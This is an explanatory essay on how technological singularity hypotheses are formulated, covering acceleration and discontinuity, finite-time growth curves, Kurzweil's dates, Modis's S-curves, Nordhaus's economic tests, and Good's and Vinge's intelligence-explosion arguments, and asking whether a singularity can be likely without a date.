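# Singularity Hypotheses: How They Are Formulated, and Whether a Technological Singularity Can Be Likely Without a Date

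## What a singularity hypothesis claims

A technological singularity is a predicted event or period in which accelerating technology causes a radical break in human history. In most versions, the break comes when artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses people in nearly every intellectual task, and people living before it can say little about life afterward. Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and novelists have written about the idea since the mid-twentieth century. Some expect the break within decades, while others consider the idea a religious fantasy presented in technical terms.

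A singularity hypothesis is a specific claim that such a break will occur, with a stated cause and sometimes a date. The best-known date is 2045, from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Whether someone can reasonably think a singularity likely without naming a year depends on what the hypothesis claims, and writers on the subject disagree about that.

### The 2012 survey and its questions

In the survey that opens the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) found that existing accounts disagree about the cause of a singularity, its timescale and what kind of thing it is. Some writers expect superhuman machines, and others expect posthumans, people whom technology has carried beyond present human limits. Writers also differ on whether a singularity would be an event or a period, and whether it would be unique or there have been earlier ones in the history of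 life and the cosmos. With so little agreement on the basics, Eden and colleagues warn, one may doubt whether the notion is coherent.

Eden (2016) later wrote in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* that critics had put forward many valid arguments against a singularity by 2009, but because of this it was still unclear which claims they were arguing against. So the editors asked their contributors to help turn the idea into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture", meaning a claim with one definite meaning that some possible observation would count against. They sent out fifteen questions. Several concern ethics, politics or the inner life of an emulated brain, but the ones that matter most for judging whether and when a singularity is likely concern evidence, conditions and dates.

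The editors asked what the conjecture's empirical content is and what evidence would refute or corroborate it. They also asked what is accelerating, and by which measure. They questioned whether Moore's law, the long-standing pattern in which the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years, has a status comparable to the laws of thermodynamics, and whether the evidence that machine intelligence has been rising justifies extrapolating the trend.

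They asked what conditions are necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design better machines, and how likely one is. They asked the same about a machine that would count as the equal of a human being and about a working emulation of a human brain. They also asked what in the history of technology or in economic theory suggests a singularity by 2050, and which milestones would show that it was approaching.

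A hypothesis can state the conditions for an intelligence explosion without predicting when one will occur. Predicting the year also requires knowing how fast the world is moving towards those conditions. A hypothesis that gives a date is publicly refuted if the date passes without the predicted event. Without a date, it has to get its empirical content from other claims, such as which trends will continue or which obstacles will be overcome. Those claims can also prove false, though this takes longer to establish and leaves more room for argument.

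The replies did not settle matters. David Wood, a technologist who reviewed the book for the *Singularity Hypotheses* blog, praised the attempt but found that the contributors often didn't address one another's arguments, and that there was "too much dissent over fundamentals" for a proper field of study to exist yet.

### Acceleration and discontinuity

Eden and colleagues found two features common to every account, despite their differences. One is acceleration, a rise over time in the growth rate of some measured quantity. Writers have picked very different quantities, such as computations per second per dollar, economic output, and the energy that flows through a system relative to its mass. Others count milestones. Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar lists the appearance of vertebrates, mammals, primates and *Homo sapiens* at ever shorter intervals. Evidence about one of these quantities does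 not apply to the others, since chips can get cheaper at an increasing rate while the economy grows no faster than before.

Discontinuity is a break after which earlier trends, measures or understanding no longer apply. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler described acceleration when they wrote in 1970 that the output of advanced societies doubled every fifteen years and that the doubling times were shrinking. They also claimed a discontinuity, that the shift to a society built on knowledge would be a bigger change than the industrial revolution.

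The survey uses these two marks to identify texts about a singularity hypothesis, not to state the conditions under which a singularity would happen. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a model in which the break comes without acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises at a constant rate. People barely notice differences among machines that are all much less intelligent than they are, so for a long time nothing seems to happen. When the machines pass through the narrow range of human ability, people see a sudden jump, although the rate of improvement has not changed. Showing that no technology is accelerating would therefore refute most of the published arguments for a singularity, but it would not show that a singularity cannot occur.

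Eden and colleagues sort the hypotheses into two scenarios. In one, progress in computing produces software minds that exceed human intelligence, usually through an intelligence explosion. In the other, people enhance themselves, especially their cognitive powers, until a posthuman race emerges that has overcome ageing and disease. Some authors expect these posthumans to keep a biological core, while others expect them to be emulations of human brains running on computers. Eden later observed that writers tend to see the artificial intelligence scenario as a grave threat and the posthuman one as a triumph, so two people arguing about "the singularity" may have opposite outcomes in mind.

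The accounts also differ over how long a singularity would last, from a few hours to a period of years. No one would need to debate whether a singularity that took an afternoon had happened, but people could live through one that took decades and disagree about whether it had begun. People already disagree about this. van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, had said the singularity has arrived. The two South African experts in the article agreed on the test for such a claim but disagreed on whether it had been met.

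### Ulam's sentence and the black hole

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life. This progress, he wrote, appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Later writers, including Eden and colleagues, present the sentence as von Neumann's own words. However, Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, although he did quote a remark of von Neumann's immediately before it, and he did not record which of them chose the word. The passage describes acceleration and a break, but it mentions neither machine intelligence nor a date.

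"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics, where a singularity is, roughly, a point at which a function is undefined or behaves badly. The simplest case is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Multiplying that function by x removes the singularity, but a singularity is essential if multiplying by any power of x doesn't remove it. The standard example is exp(−1/x) at zero. As x falls towards zero from above, this function and all its rates of change also go to zero, but the ordinary method of continuing a function past a point from its behaviour there fails. In *What is a singularity?* (2014), a complaint about how loosely futurists use the word, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder guesses that von Neumann had this in mind, a point beyond which prediction fails. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, in *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011), guess instead that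 he meant a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The single sentence in an obituary is not enough evidence to decide between these readings.

Eden and colleagues think the word "singularity" now appeals to people more because of black holes than because of mathematics. The metaphor has two parts. At the centre of a black hole, according to general relativity, density and the curvature of spacetime become infinite, which means they are no longer meaningful quantities. In the same way, an IQ score might stop meaning anything for a mind far beyond the human range. Around the centre is the event horizon, a boundary that outside observers cannot see past and that nothing can return from. Likewise, people before a singularity could not foresee or understand what comes after it. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the term, emphasised this failure of understanding.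 In his 1993 essay, which circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he called the singularity a point "where our old models must be discarded".

This is loose physics. Hossenfelder points out that the horizon and the singularity are different places, and that nothing special happens to a traveller who crosses the horizon except that they cannot return. She adds that most physicists expect quantum effects to remove the singularity at the centre. Yoram Hirshfeld (2011), in *Mathematical singularity and technological singularity*, compares the confusion to applying Euclid's theorems to love triangles. The complaint is fair, but it applies only to the name, because a radical break in human history does not require anything to become infinite. Sandberg lists infinite progress as one of nine meanings that authors have given the term, but adds that few if any of them find it plausible. He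 regrets that the word has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

The astrophysicist Piet Hut goes further, arguing in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017) that when a physical theory yields an infinity, physicists conclude that the theory has reached its limit. For example, an early model of the atom had electrons orbiting the nucleus like planets, but its equations implied that the electrons would crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics instead of concluding that atoms were singularities. Hut concludes that predictions of a technological singularity make the mistake that the physicists avoided. Nagy and colleagues start from the same premise and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that if a trend points to infinity at a certain date, it must break down before then, and that the breakdown will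 be a change of regime, which is what a singularity was supposed to be.

Nagy and colleagues use an example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to human population growth and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the trend broke long before it, mostly because people began to have fewer children. The infinity did signal a change of regime, as Nagy and colleagues say such infinities do, but it gave only a latest possible date for the end of the trend and did not show what would replace it. Growth in computing that fits a similar curve could end in superintelligence or in a plateau.

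### Exponential growth and growth that outruns it

Much of the later argument depends on how fast something grows. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, though people often use the word for any steep growth. The physicist Richard Jones gives the example of engineers who must make a device 20 percent better every year. While they succeed, the device improves exponentially, and each year's gain is larger than the last. Jones explains in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* that such a curve never becomes infinite at any date. For that to happen, the 20 percent rate would itself have to keep rising.

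Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising can be super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Even super-exponential growth need not reach infinity. The table shows three invented quantities that each start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

| Year | Exponential: doubles every ten years | Super-exponential, always finite | Super-exponential, infinite at year 20 |
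| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 12 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 16 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | no finite value |
| 30 | 8 | 512 | the curve has ended |

The middle quantity has doubled once after ten years, four times after twenty and nine times after thirty. It grows far faster than the exponential, but its value is finite on every date. In the last column, the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into twenty years. This is a finite-time singularity, and the philosopher Toby Ord traces the futurists' word to it rather than to black holes. Moravec's (2003) *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* gives a formula for a family of such curves, (n/(n − t))ⁿ, which becomes infinite at time t = n. The last column is the case n = 1, with time counted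 in units of twenty years. With a larger n, the curve is closer to an ordinary exponential and becomes infinite later. In Moravec's equation, the growth rate of x is x raised to the power (n + 1)/n. Lowering that power from 2 to 1.1 delays the infinity from time 1 to time 10, so a forecaster would need to know the power very precisely to get a date from such a curve.

Whether anything real grows like this is disputed. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), finds no theoretical reason to expect a literal infinity in machine intelligence and adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. Nagy and colleagues had earlier tested six long-run trends in information technology and rejected plain exponential growth in all six, which is evidence against the second claim. They did not claim that their result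 supports a literal infinity, and it does not, because a period of super-exponential growth can end. Jones reads the industrial revolution as an example, in which the rate of technical change rose and then settled at a higher level.

### Three schools and a third mark

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, divided the field differently in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

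The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, represented mainly by Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, which let forecasters date new technologies with fair precision. The core claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school is that human brains have produced all technical progress so far, so once something smarter exists, the future will differ in kind from everything before it. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart, just as predicting a superhuman chess program's moves would require playing as well as the program. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigned the mathematician I. J. Good and himself, is that minds made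 smarter by technology can in turn build better technology for making minds smarter. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so intelligence quickly rises far past the human level before it meets physical limits.

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky noted, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting something that is unpredictable on the strong Event Horizon view. They are also assuming that progress will continue at the old human pace, whereas on the strong Intelligence Explosion view machines will set a faster one. Yudkowsky complained of people who mash the three views together into "Singularity paste".

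Of the six claims in his scheme, only the strong claim of Accelerating Change gives a way to predict dates. Someone who rejects its smooth curves, and therefore has no basis for a date, can still hold all three core claims and either of the other two strong claims.

Sandberg's list is longer because he was collecting usages as well as arguments. Besides the meanings already mentioned, it includes a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and the moment when accelerating technological growth begins to slow. Yudkowsky had rejected the last of these because it only defines a point on a curve and gives no reason to think the point important. Requiring such a reason seems a sound rule for deciding what counts as a hypothesis.

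Eden returned to the definition in 2016 and added a third mark, superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. According to a footnote, the 2012 version left it out because it was thought to be implied. The addition matters more than the footnote suggests, because it excludes the Tofflers' account, which has acceleration and a great historical divide but no superhuman minds. The three marks also make it possible to pinpoint where the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who wrote for the 2012 volume, disagrees with the others. He accepts acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above the earlier ones that produced stars, life and brains.

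The third mark is also the hardest to check. Eden conceded that psychologists' accounts of human intelligence had not helped anyone measure artificial intelligence, and he listed whether one can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent as an open question. The survey's opening description puts the singularity before the middle of the twenty-first century, as do the accounts from which Eden drew his three marks. This time frame comes from the literature that he and his colleagues were reading. None of the marks contains a year, so a hypothesis could have all three and place the event in 2300.

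### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says "I believe in the singularity" may be asserting any of four things:

- A singularity is possible.
- It will happen eventually.
- It will happen by some year T.
- Once it begins, it will be fast.

The claim about year T entails that a singularity will happen eventually, which entails that it is possible, but neither entailment holds in reverse. The claim about speed describes what a singularity would be like if one began, so a person could think a singularity very unlikely and still be sure that it would be over in a week.

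The four claims also rest on different evidence. To argue that superintelligence is possible, it may be enough to show that nothing in physics or in the nature of minds rules it out. To argue that it will be developed, one also needs grounds for thinking that people will keep trying and will not meet a problem they cannot solve. A claim about the date requires rates of progress and some idea of how much progress is still needed. A claim about speed requires an account of how long each round of improvement takes and what it has to wait for.

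Marta, a hypothetical engineer, designs power stations. She regards brains as physical systems and knows of no law that would keep engineers from building something better, so she accepts that a singularity is possible. She expects research to continue for as long as industrial civilisation does, and she puts the chance of a singularity ever happening at 75 percent. She puts the chance of one by 2050 at 15 percent, because she cannot tell how many hard problems are left. She rejects the claim that the transition would be fast. She thinks better machines will need new factories and grid connections, which take years to build, so she expects any transition to take two decades.

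This is consistent. It would be inconsistent to give a singularity a 15 percent chance of ever happening and a 40 percent chance of happening by 2050, because the chance that it ever happens includes the chance that it happens by 2050.

Suppose 2050 arrives without a singularity. Marta had placed 15 of her 75 points before that year, which leaves 60 of the 85 points still open. If she has learned nothing else in the meantime, her confidence that a singularity will ever come should fall from 75 percent to about 71. A colleague who was also 75 percent confident but had placed 70 of those points before 2050 would be left with 5 out of 30, or about 17 percent. His confidence falls much further because he had mostly expected a singularity before 2050. Anyone who wants to test Marta's belief before then has to examine her reasons by asking whether physics allows what she thinks it allows and whether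 the research will continue.

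## The argument from accelerating technology

The best-known case for a singularity is an extrapolation. Eden and colleagues call it the Argument from Acceleration and give it four steps. Technological progress has long been accelerating. There are good reasons to think the acceleration will continue for at least several more decades. If it does, technology will become powerful enough to transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies. Therefore, such a transformation is likely.

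The argument is inductive, so true premises would only make its conclusion probable. Critics mostly attack the second step. The third deserves at least as much scrutiny, because it connects a rising curve to a change in human life, and data about the curve cannot establish that connection. None of the steps specifies a year, so to predict one, a forecaster has to choose a quantity, project it forward and decide how much of it is enough for a singularity.

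### Henry Adams's shrinking phases

The American historian Henry Adams was probably the first to try this with a formula. In "The Law of Acceleration" (1904), he measured technological progress by the amount of coal society burned. In "The Rule of Phase" (1909), he divided history into phases, including the Religious, Mechanical, Electrical and Ethereal, and proposed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the previous one.

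Adams dated the Mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, a span of 300 years. The Electrical phase would then last about 17 years and the Ethereal phase about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. He added that the Mechanical phase might last a century longer. In that case the next two phases would last 20 and four and a half years, and the limit would come in about 2025. Eden and colleagues report this later date and remark on how close it is to modern forecasts.

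The closeness is a coincidence. Moving the end of one phase by a century moved the limit by slightly more than a century, so the date depended almost entirely on when Adams thought the Mechanical phase had ended. The rule's answer also depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years instead of 17.

### Population and a finite date

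The economist Michael Kremer had a better reason for expecting acceleration. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he used estimates of world population going back a million years and found that, for most of that time, larger populations grew at a faster percentage rate. He argued that more people have more ideas, which everyone can then use. Until recently, the resulting technology mostly increased the population instead of making each person richer, and the additional people had further ideas.

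Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By about 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology was, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

If the growth rate is proportional to the population, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve has a finite-time singularity. A population of one billion that starts growing at 0.5 percent a year would double in 100 years and reach infinity in 200. Von Foerster's 1960 curve, which reaches infinity in November 2026, has nearly this form.

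World population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent, although the population has more than doubled. Kremer's model allowed for this, because it assumed that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced more people, so the loop no longer implied a singularity at a finite date.

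One commenter in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* suggests that population growth may have driven past economic acceleration too, in which case nobody should expect the acceleration to resume on its own. Machines that did research might take the place of the missing people. A forecast would then depend on when such machines arrive, which we can't infer from population records.

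### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's version of the argument is the strongest because he has a long record of measurements and a mechanism to explain it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts with a feedback loop in which an evolutionary process uses the methods from one stage to create the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Its rate of progress therefore rises exponentially. As the process becomes more effective, people also devote more resources to it, which increases the rate of exponential growth itself.

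His main evidence is a chart of how much computing speed $1,000, adjusted for inflation, bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curve upward on a scale where ordinary exponential growth would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

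The machines on the chart used five different technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He agreed that each paradigm reaches its limits, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But engineers had already switched paradigms four times, and he expected them to switch again, to three-dimensional circuits. Showing that the current kind of chip has limits therefore does not, alone, refute his argument.

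To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the computing capacity of a human brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains, roughly the human race, would perform 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049.

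These dates are not very sensitive to errors in estimating the brain's computation. If the brain needs ten times as much as Kurzweil thought, his formula delays the first date by only about three years. But these are dates for hardware. Kurzweil calls capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence and expects the software to come largely from scanning brains and copying their design. His chart of computer prices provides no evidence about how long that will take.

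The year 2045 comes from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy roughly the capacity of all human brains, and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation. Since a trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of the human race. He considered this change deep enough to call the Singularity. But the threshold of a billion does not follow from the curve. With a threshold of a million, the date would have been roughly seven years earlier on the curve in his 2001 essay.

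Kurzweil has kept to 2045 as the date of the Singularity. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will pass human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and by 2045 people will connect their brains to it and become a million times more intelligent. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) still gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human being can and 2045 for the Singularity, but quotes him as promising a billionfold increase. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they differ by a factor of a thousand and are both given for 2045, so he can hardly be deriving the year directly from a growth curve.

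### Exponentials and S-curves

In "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", a chapter in the collection edited by Eden and colleagues, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects mainly that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard formula is X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which growth is half complete and a sets the steepness. Yearly growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few to breed, and slowly again later because little grass is left.

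Early on, almost all the growth is still to come, so only the first factor matters and the curve is nearly exponential. The table compares an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every two years with two S-curves that start the same way but have different ceilings.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
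| 14 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 91,293 |

After ten years the three quantities differ by about 3 percent, much less than the difference between two computers on sale in the same year. A forecaster with only those ten years of data could not tell whether the quantity would stop at 1,000, at 100,000 or never. In general, when an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by the fraction p/(1 − p). The gap is 11 percent when the S-curve is a tenth of the way up, and 15 percent when it is 13 percent of the way up, which Modis takes as the point where people would notice. By the halfway point, the exponential is twice as high.

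Modis draws a stronger conclusion from this than it supports. If a trend still looks exponential, it has probably reached less than 13 percent of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least seven times the present level. To get a maximum, Modis assumes that a process cannot seriously affect society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, and concludes that trends which already matter have roughly a factor of ten left to grow. He supports the assumption with a few examples, such as American oil production, where the ceiling is already known or has been estimated by fitting a curve, but the ceiling for computing is still in dispute.

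Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to find a ceiling. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow by at most another factor of eight, and thought Poulson, an Intel processor due in 2012, would help confirm the S-curve. Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, but Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip from 2022, has 80 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a time at 33 percent of people, but by 2024 about two-thirds of people worldwide were online.

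Modis is more convincing about lists of milestones, which many writers use to show that history is speeding up. A prominent chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book shows such a list, based on data Modis had collected. Modis had grouped 302 events from fifteen timelines into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Only one timeline covered the whole period with dates. He had added the dates to another himself, and a third consisted of his own guesses. He also assumed that all milestones were equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next. Together, these assumptions mean that milestones that are closer together automatically bring faster change.

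He then fitted two curves to the list. The exponential predicted milestones in 2009 and 2015, one every six days by 2022, and an infinite amount of change within another year. That prediction has failed. The S-curve predicted the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. Modis doubted that the list showed any real acceleration, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. For example, an acquaintance had told him to add Facebook, but he wondered whether anyone would know what it was in a thousand years.

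### The replies to Modis

Kurzweil replied in print that he had already made the same point about S-curves. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, and a new paradigm takes over as the old one levels off, so overall growth continues. He also complains that most of Modis's examples, which include car accidents, AIDS deaths and nuclear power, are irrelevant to his law because they are not information technologies. He says that even transistor counts belong to a single paradigm, and that the right measure is calculations per second per dollar, which had not slowed.

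The reply answers the point about car accidents, but it narrows the law. In 2001 Kurzweil had written that his law applies to "all of technology", but by 2012 he was defending it only for information technology. The narrower law has much better evidence behind it. It is less useful for the third step of the argument, which also concerns bodies and economies, because cheap calculation does not by itself build houses or cure diseases.

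Modis had anticipated the point about successive paradigms. He argued that a chain of small S-curves can itself form a large S-curve, so the whole series levels off too. Kurzweil accepts a final ceiling, but calculates from the physics of computation that it is still trillions of times above the present level. He notes that computing has already improved by a factor of trillions. The two disagree about the ceiling's height by a factor of at least a hundred billion, and neither derives it from the trend.

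Vinge, replying in the same volume, asks instead how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level. Progress that levelled off after reaching it could still lead to a singularity, but even a century of perfect exponential growth would not if it stopped short. Vinge expects progress to reach the level unless a catastrophe such as nuclear war intervenes, but describes his view of the largest scales as "intuition and hope".

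### Economic tests

An economy-wide transformation should show up in economic statistics, and Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of one in American data. He points out that fast improvement in computers need not speed up the whole economy, because people still need food and production still needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when their relative prices change. If it is above one, businesses shift their spending towards ever-cheaper information technology, which helps to produce more of itself, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below one, the inputs that improve slowly limit overall growth, and further gains in computing eventually stop mattering.

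In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce, and capital that becomes 10 percent more effective each year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Nordhaus defines the economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year, and proposes six tests for whether it is approaching.

| Test | What the American data showed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above one? | Close to one, and possibly on either side | Ambiguous |
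| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The overall ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, from a low level | Positive, but more than a century away |
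| Do unmeasured gains in computing show up as productivity growth in other industries? | No broad rise | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His negative results are good evidence that no economic takeoff was under way by 2014. The century-long waits he projected are much weaker evidence that the singularity is far off, because he extended slow trends at a steady pace, and under the hypothesis he was testing the pace would not stay steady. In his own simulation, growth looks ordinary for decades before it explodes. A sudden advance in AI research might also not show up in national accounts at first, since businesses would need time to put it to use.

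The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues these tests. It starts from the six indicators in Nordhaus (2021), the published version of the paper, and sets rules for scoring the evidence from each. The lab warns that positive readings would be consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but would not prove that it was coming.

Commentators already disagree about the second test. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* took the opposite view, citing an estimate that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year before, but that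 only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day. Even if productivity growth did double from one or two percent, it would still be far below 20 percent.

### Chaisson's long view

Chaisson's view that the coming transition is not unique rests on his study of energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second per gram of its mass. He estimates it at about 30,000 ergs per second per gram for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 100,000 for early farmers and 2 million for people in today's richest countries. He finds that it has risen at an increasing rate over 14 billion years, from galaxies through plants and animals to human societies. He sees no sign in this trend that the next step will differ in kind from earlier ones.

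The result depends heavily on the measure. By Chaisson's figures, energy rate density rose only about fourfold between ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, and a modern laptop, while Kurzweil estimates that computing per dollar improved by a factor of trillions. Modis admires Chaisson's attempt but objects that, measured by energy rate density, a jet engine would be a thousand times more complex than a mammal.

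Even if it rested on a better measure, Chaisson's conclusion would not refute the Argument from Acceleration, because the argument's third step predicts a radical change in human life. A change could be routine on a cosmic scale and still be the largest that people have ever experienced.

### What a trend can establish

A trend's long history is a reason to expect it to continue for a while. Kurzweil's trend had lasted for a century and survived four changes of technology, so a sceptic in 2001 would have needed to point to a specific obstacle to justify betting that it would stop within a few years. The argument is weaker for longer forecasts, because the record does not show where the limit is.

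A trend can also date an event if the event consists of the measured quantity reaching a known level, such as the price of a given amount of computing falling to a certain figure. Trends in computing can't date superintelligence this way, because nobody knows how much computing it needs. Suppose that speed per dollar doubles every two years and that the amount required is uncertain by a factor of a million. A million is about twenty doublings, so the date is uncertain by about forty years even if the trend holds exactly. If researchers also lack some essential idea, the trend doesn't show when they will find it.

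Someone could accept this and still think a singularity likely if they had reason to believe that the ceiling on technology is higher than the level a singularity requires. That reason would have to come from physics or from an account of how intelligence can be improved, because past growth does not show where the ceiling is or what level a singularity requires.

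## The argument from machines that design better machines

A singularity might also come about through machines that design better machines, an argument that doesn't depend on extending a curve. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. There would then be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

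Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument contains no date, so the failed forecast doesn't count against it. The argument fails only if one of its premises is false, and Good left several of them unstated.

### What Good left unstated

Good's machine is by definition a better designer than any single person, but designing a modern computer takes thousands of specialists working together. A machine could outperform each of them and still be a worse designer than the whole industry. To design better computers than the industry does, it might have to work much faster than people or run in many copies.

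The argument also assumes that design ability keeps rising with intelligence, even at levels nobody has observed. Each machine has to improve on its designer by enough, and this has to be repeatable many times. The table shows why the size of the improvements matters. In each column, human designers start at an arbitrary level of 1 and build a first machine that is 10 percent better.

| Generation | Every gain is 10 percent | Each gain is half the last (10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on) | Each gain is 10 percent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3 percent and so on) |
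| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

In every column, each machine designs a better one, but only steady 10 percent gains produce anything like an explosion. When each gain is half the previous one, intelligence stays less than 22 percent above the human level. When the 10 percent gain is divided by the generation number, intelligence has no ceiling, but reaching a level of 100 takes about 60 billion billion generations. So Good's conclusion doesn't follow even if machines can keep designing better machines forever.

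The argument also does not give the length of a generation. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at a month each and nearly five centuries at a decade each.

### Vinge's four routes

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) added that progress will be much faster once minds above the human level are driving it, and that it will probably include the creation of still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. He compared this with the arrival of human beings. Other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still might outpace people in the same way. The comparison is suggestive, but it is a single case and doesn't show that another such speedup is possible.

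Vinge also described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network and its users might together become a superhuman mind.
- People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. If the four were independent and each had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 percent. But they are not independent, because he also wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, so one obstacle could block all three.

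Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of researchers suggested that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could put the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If they were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would not be able to automate the design of ever more complex machines. Computing per dollar kept improving through that decade, so this sign of failure did not appear, which is a modest success for his hypothesis.

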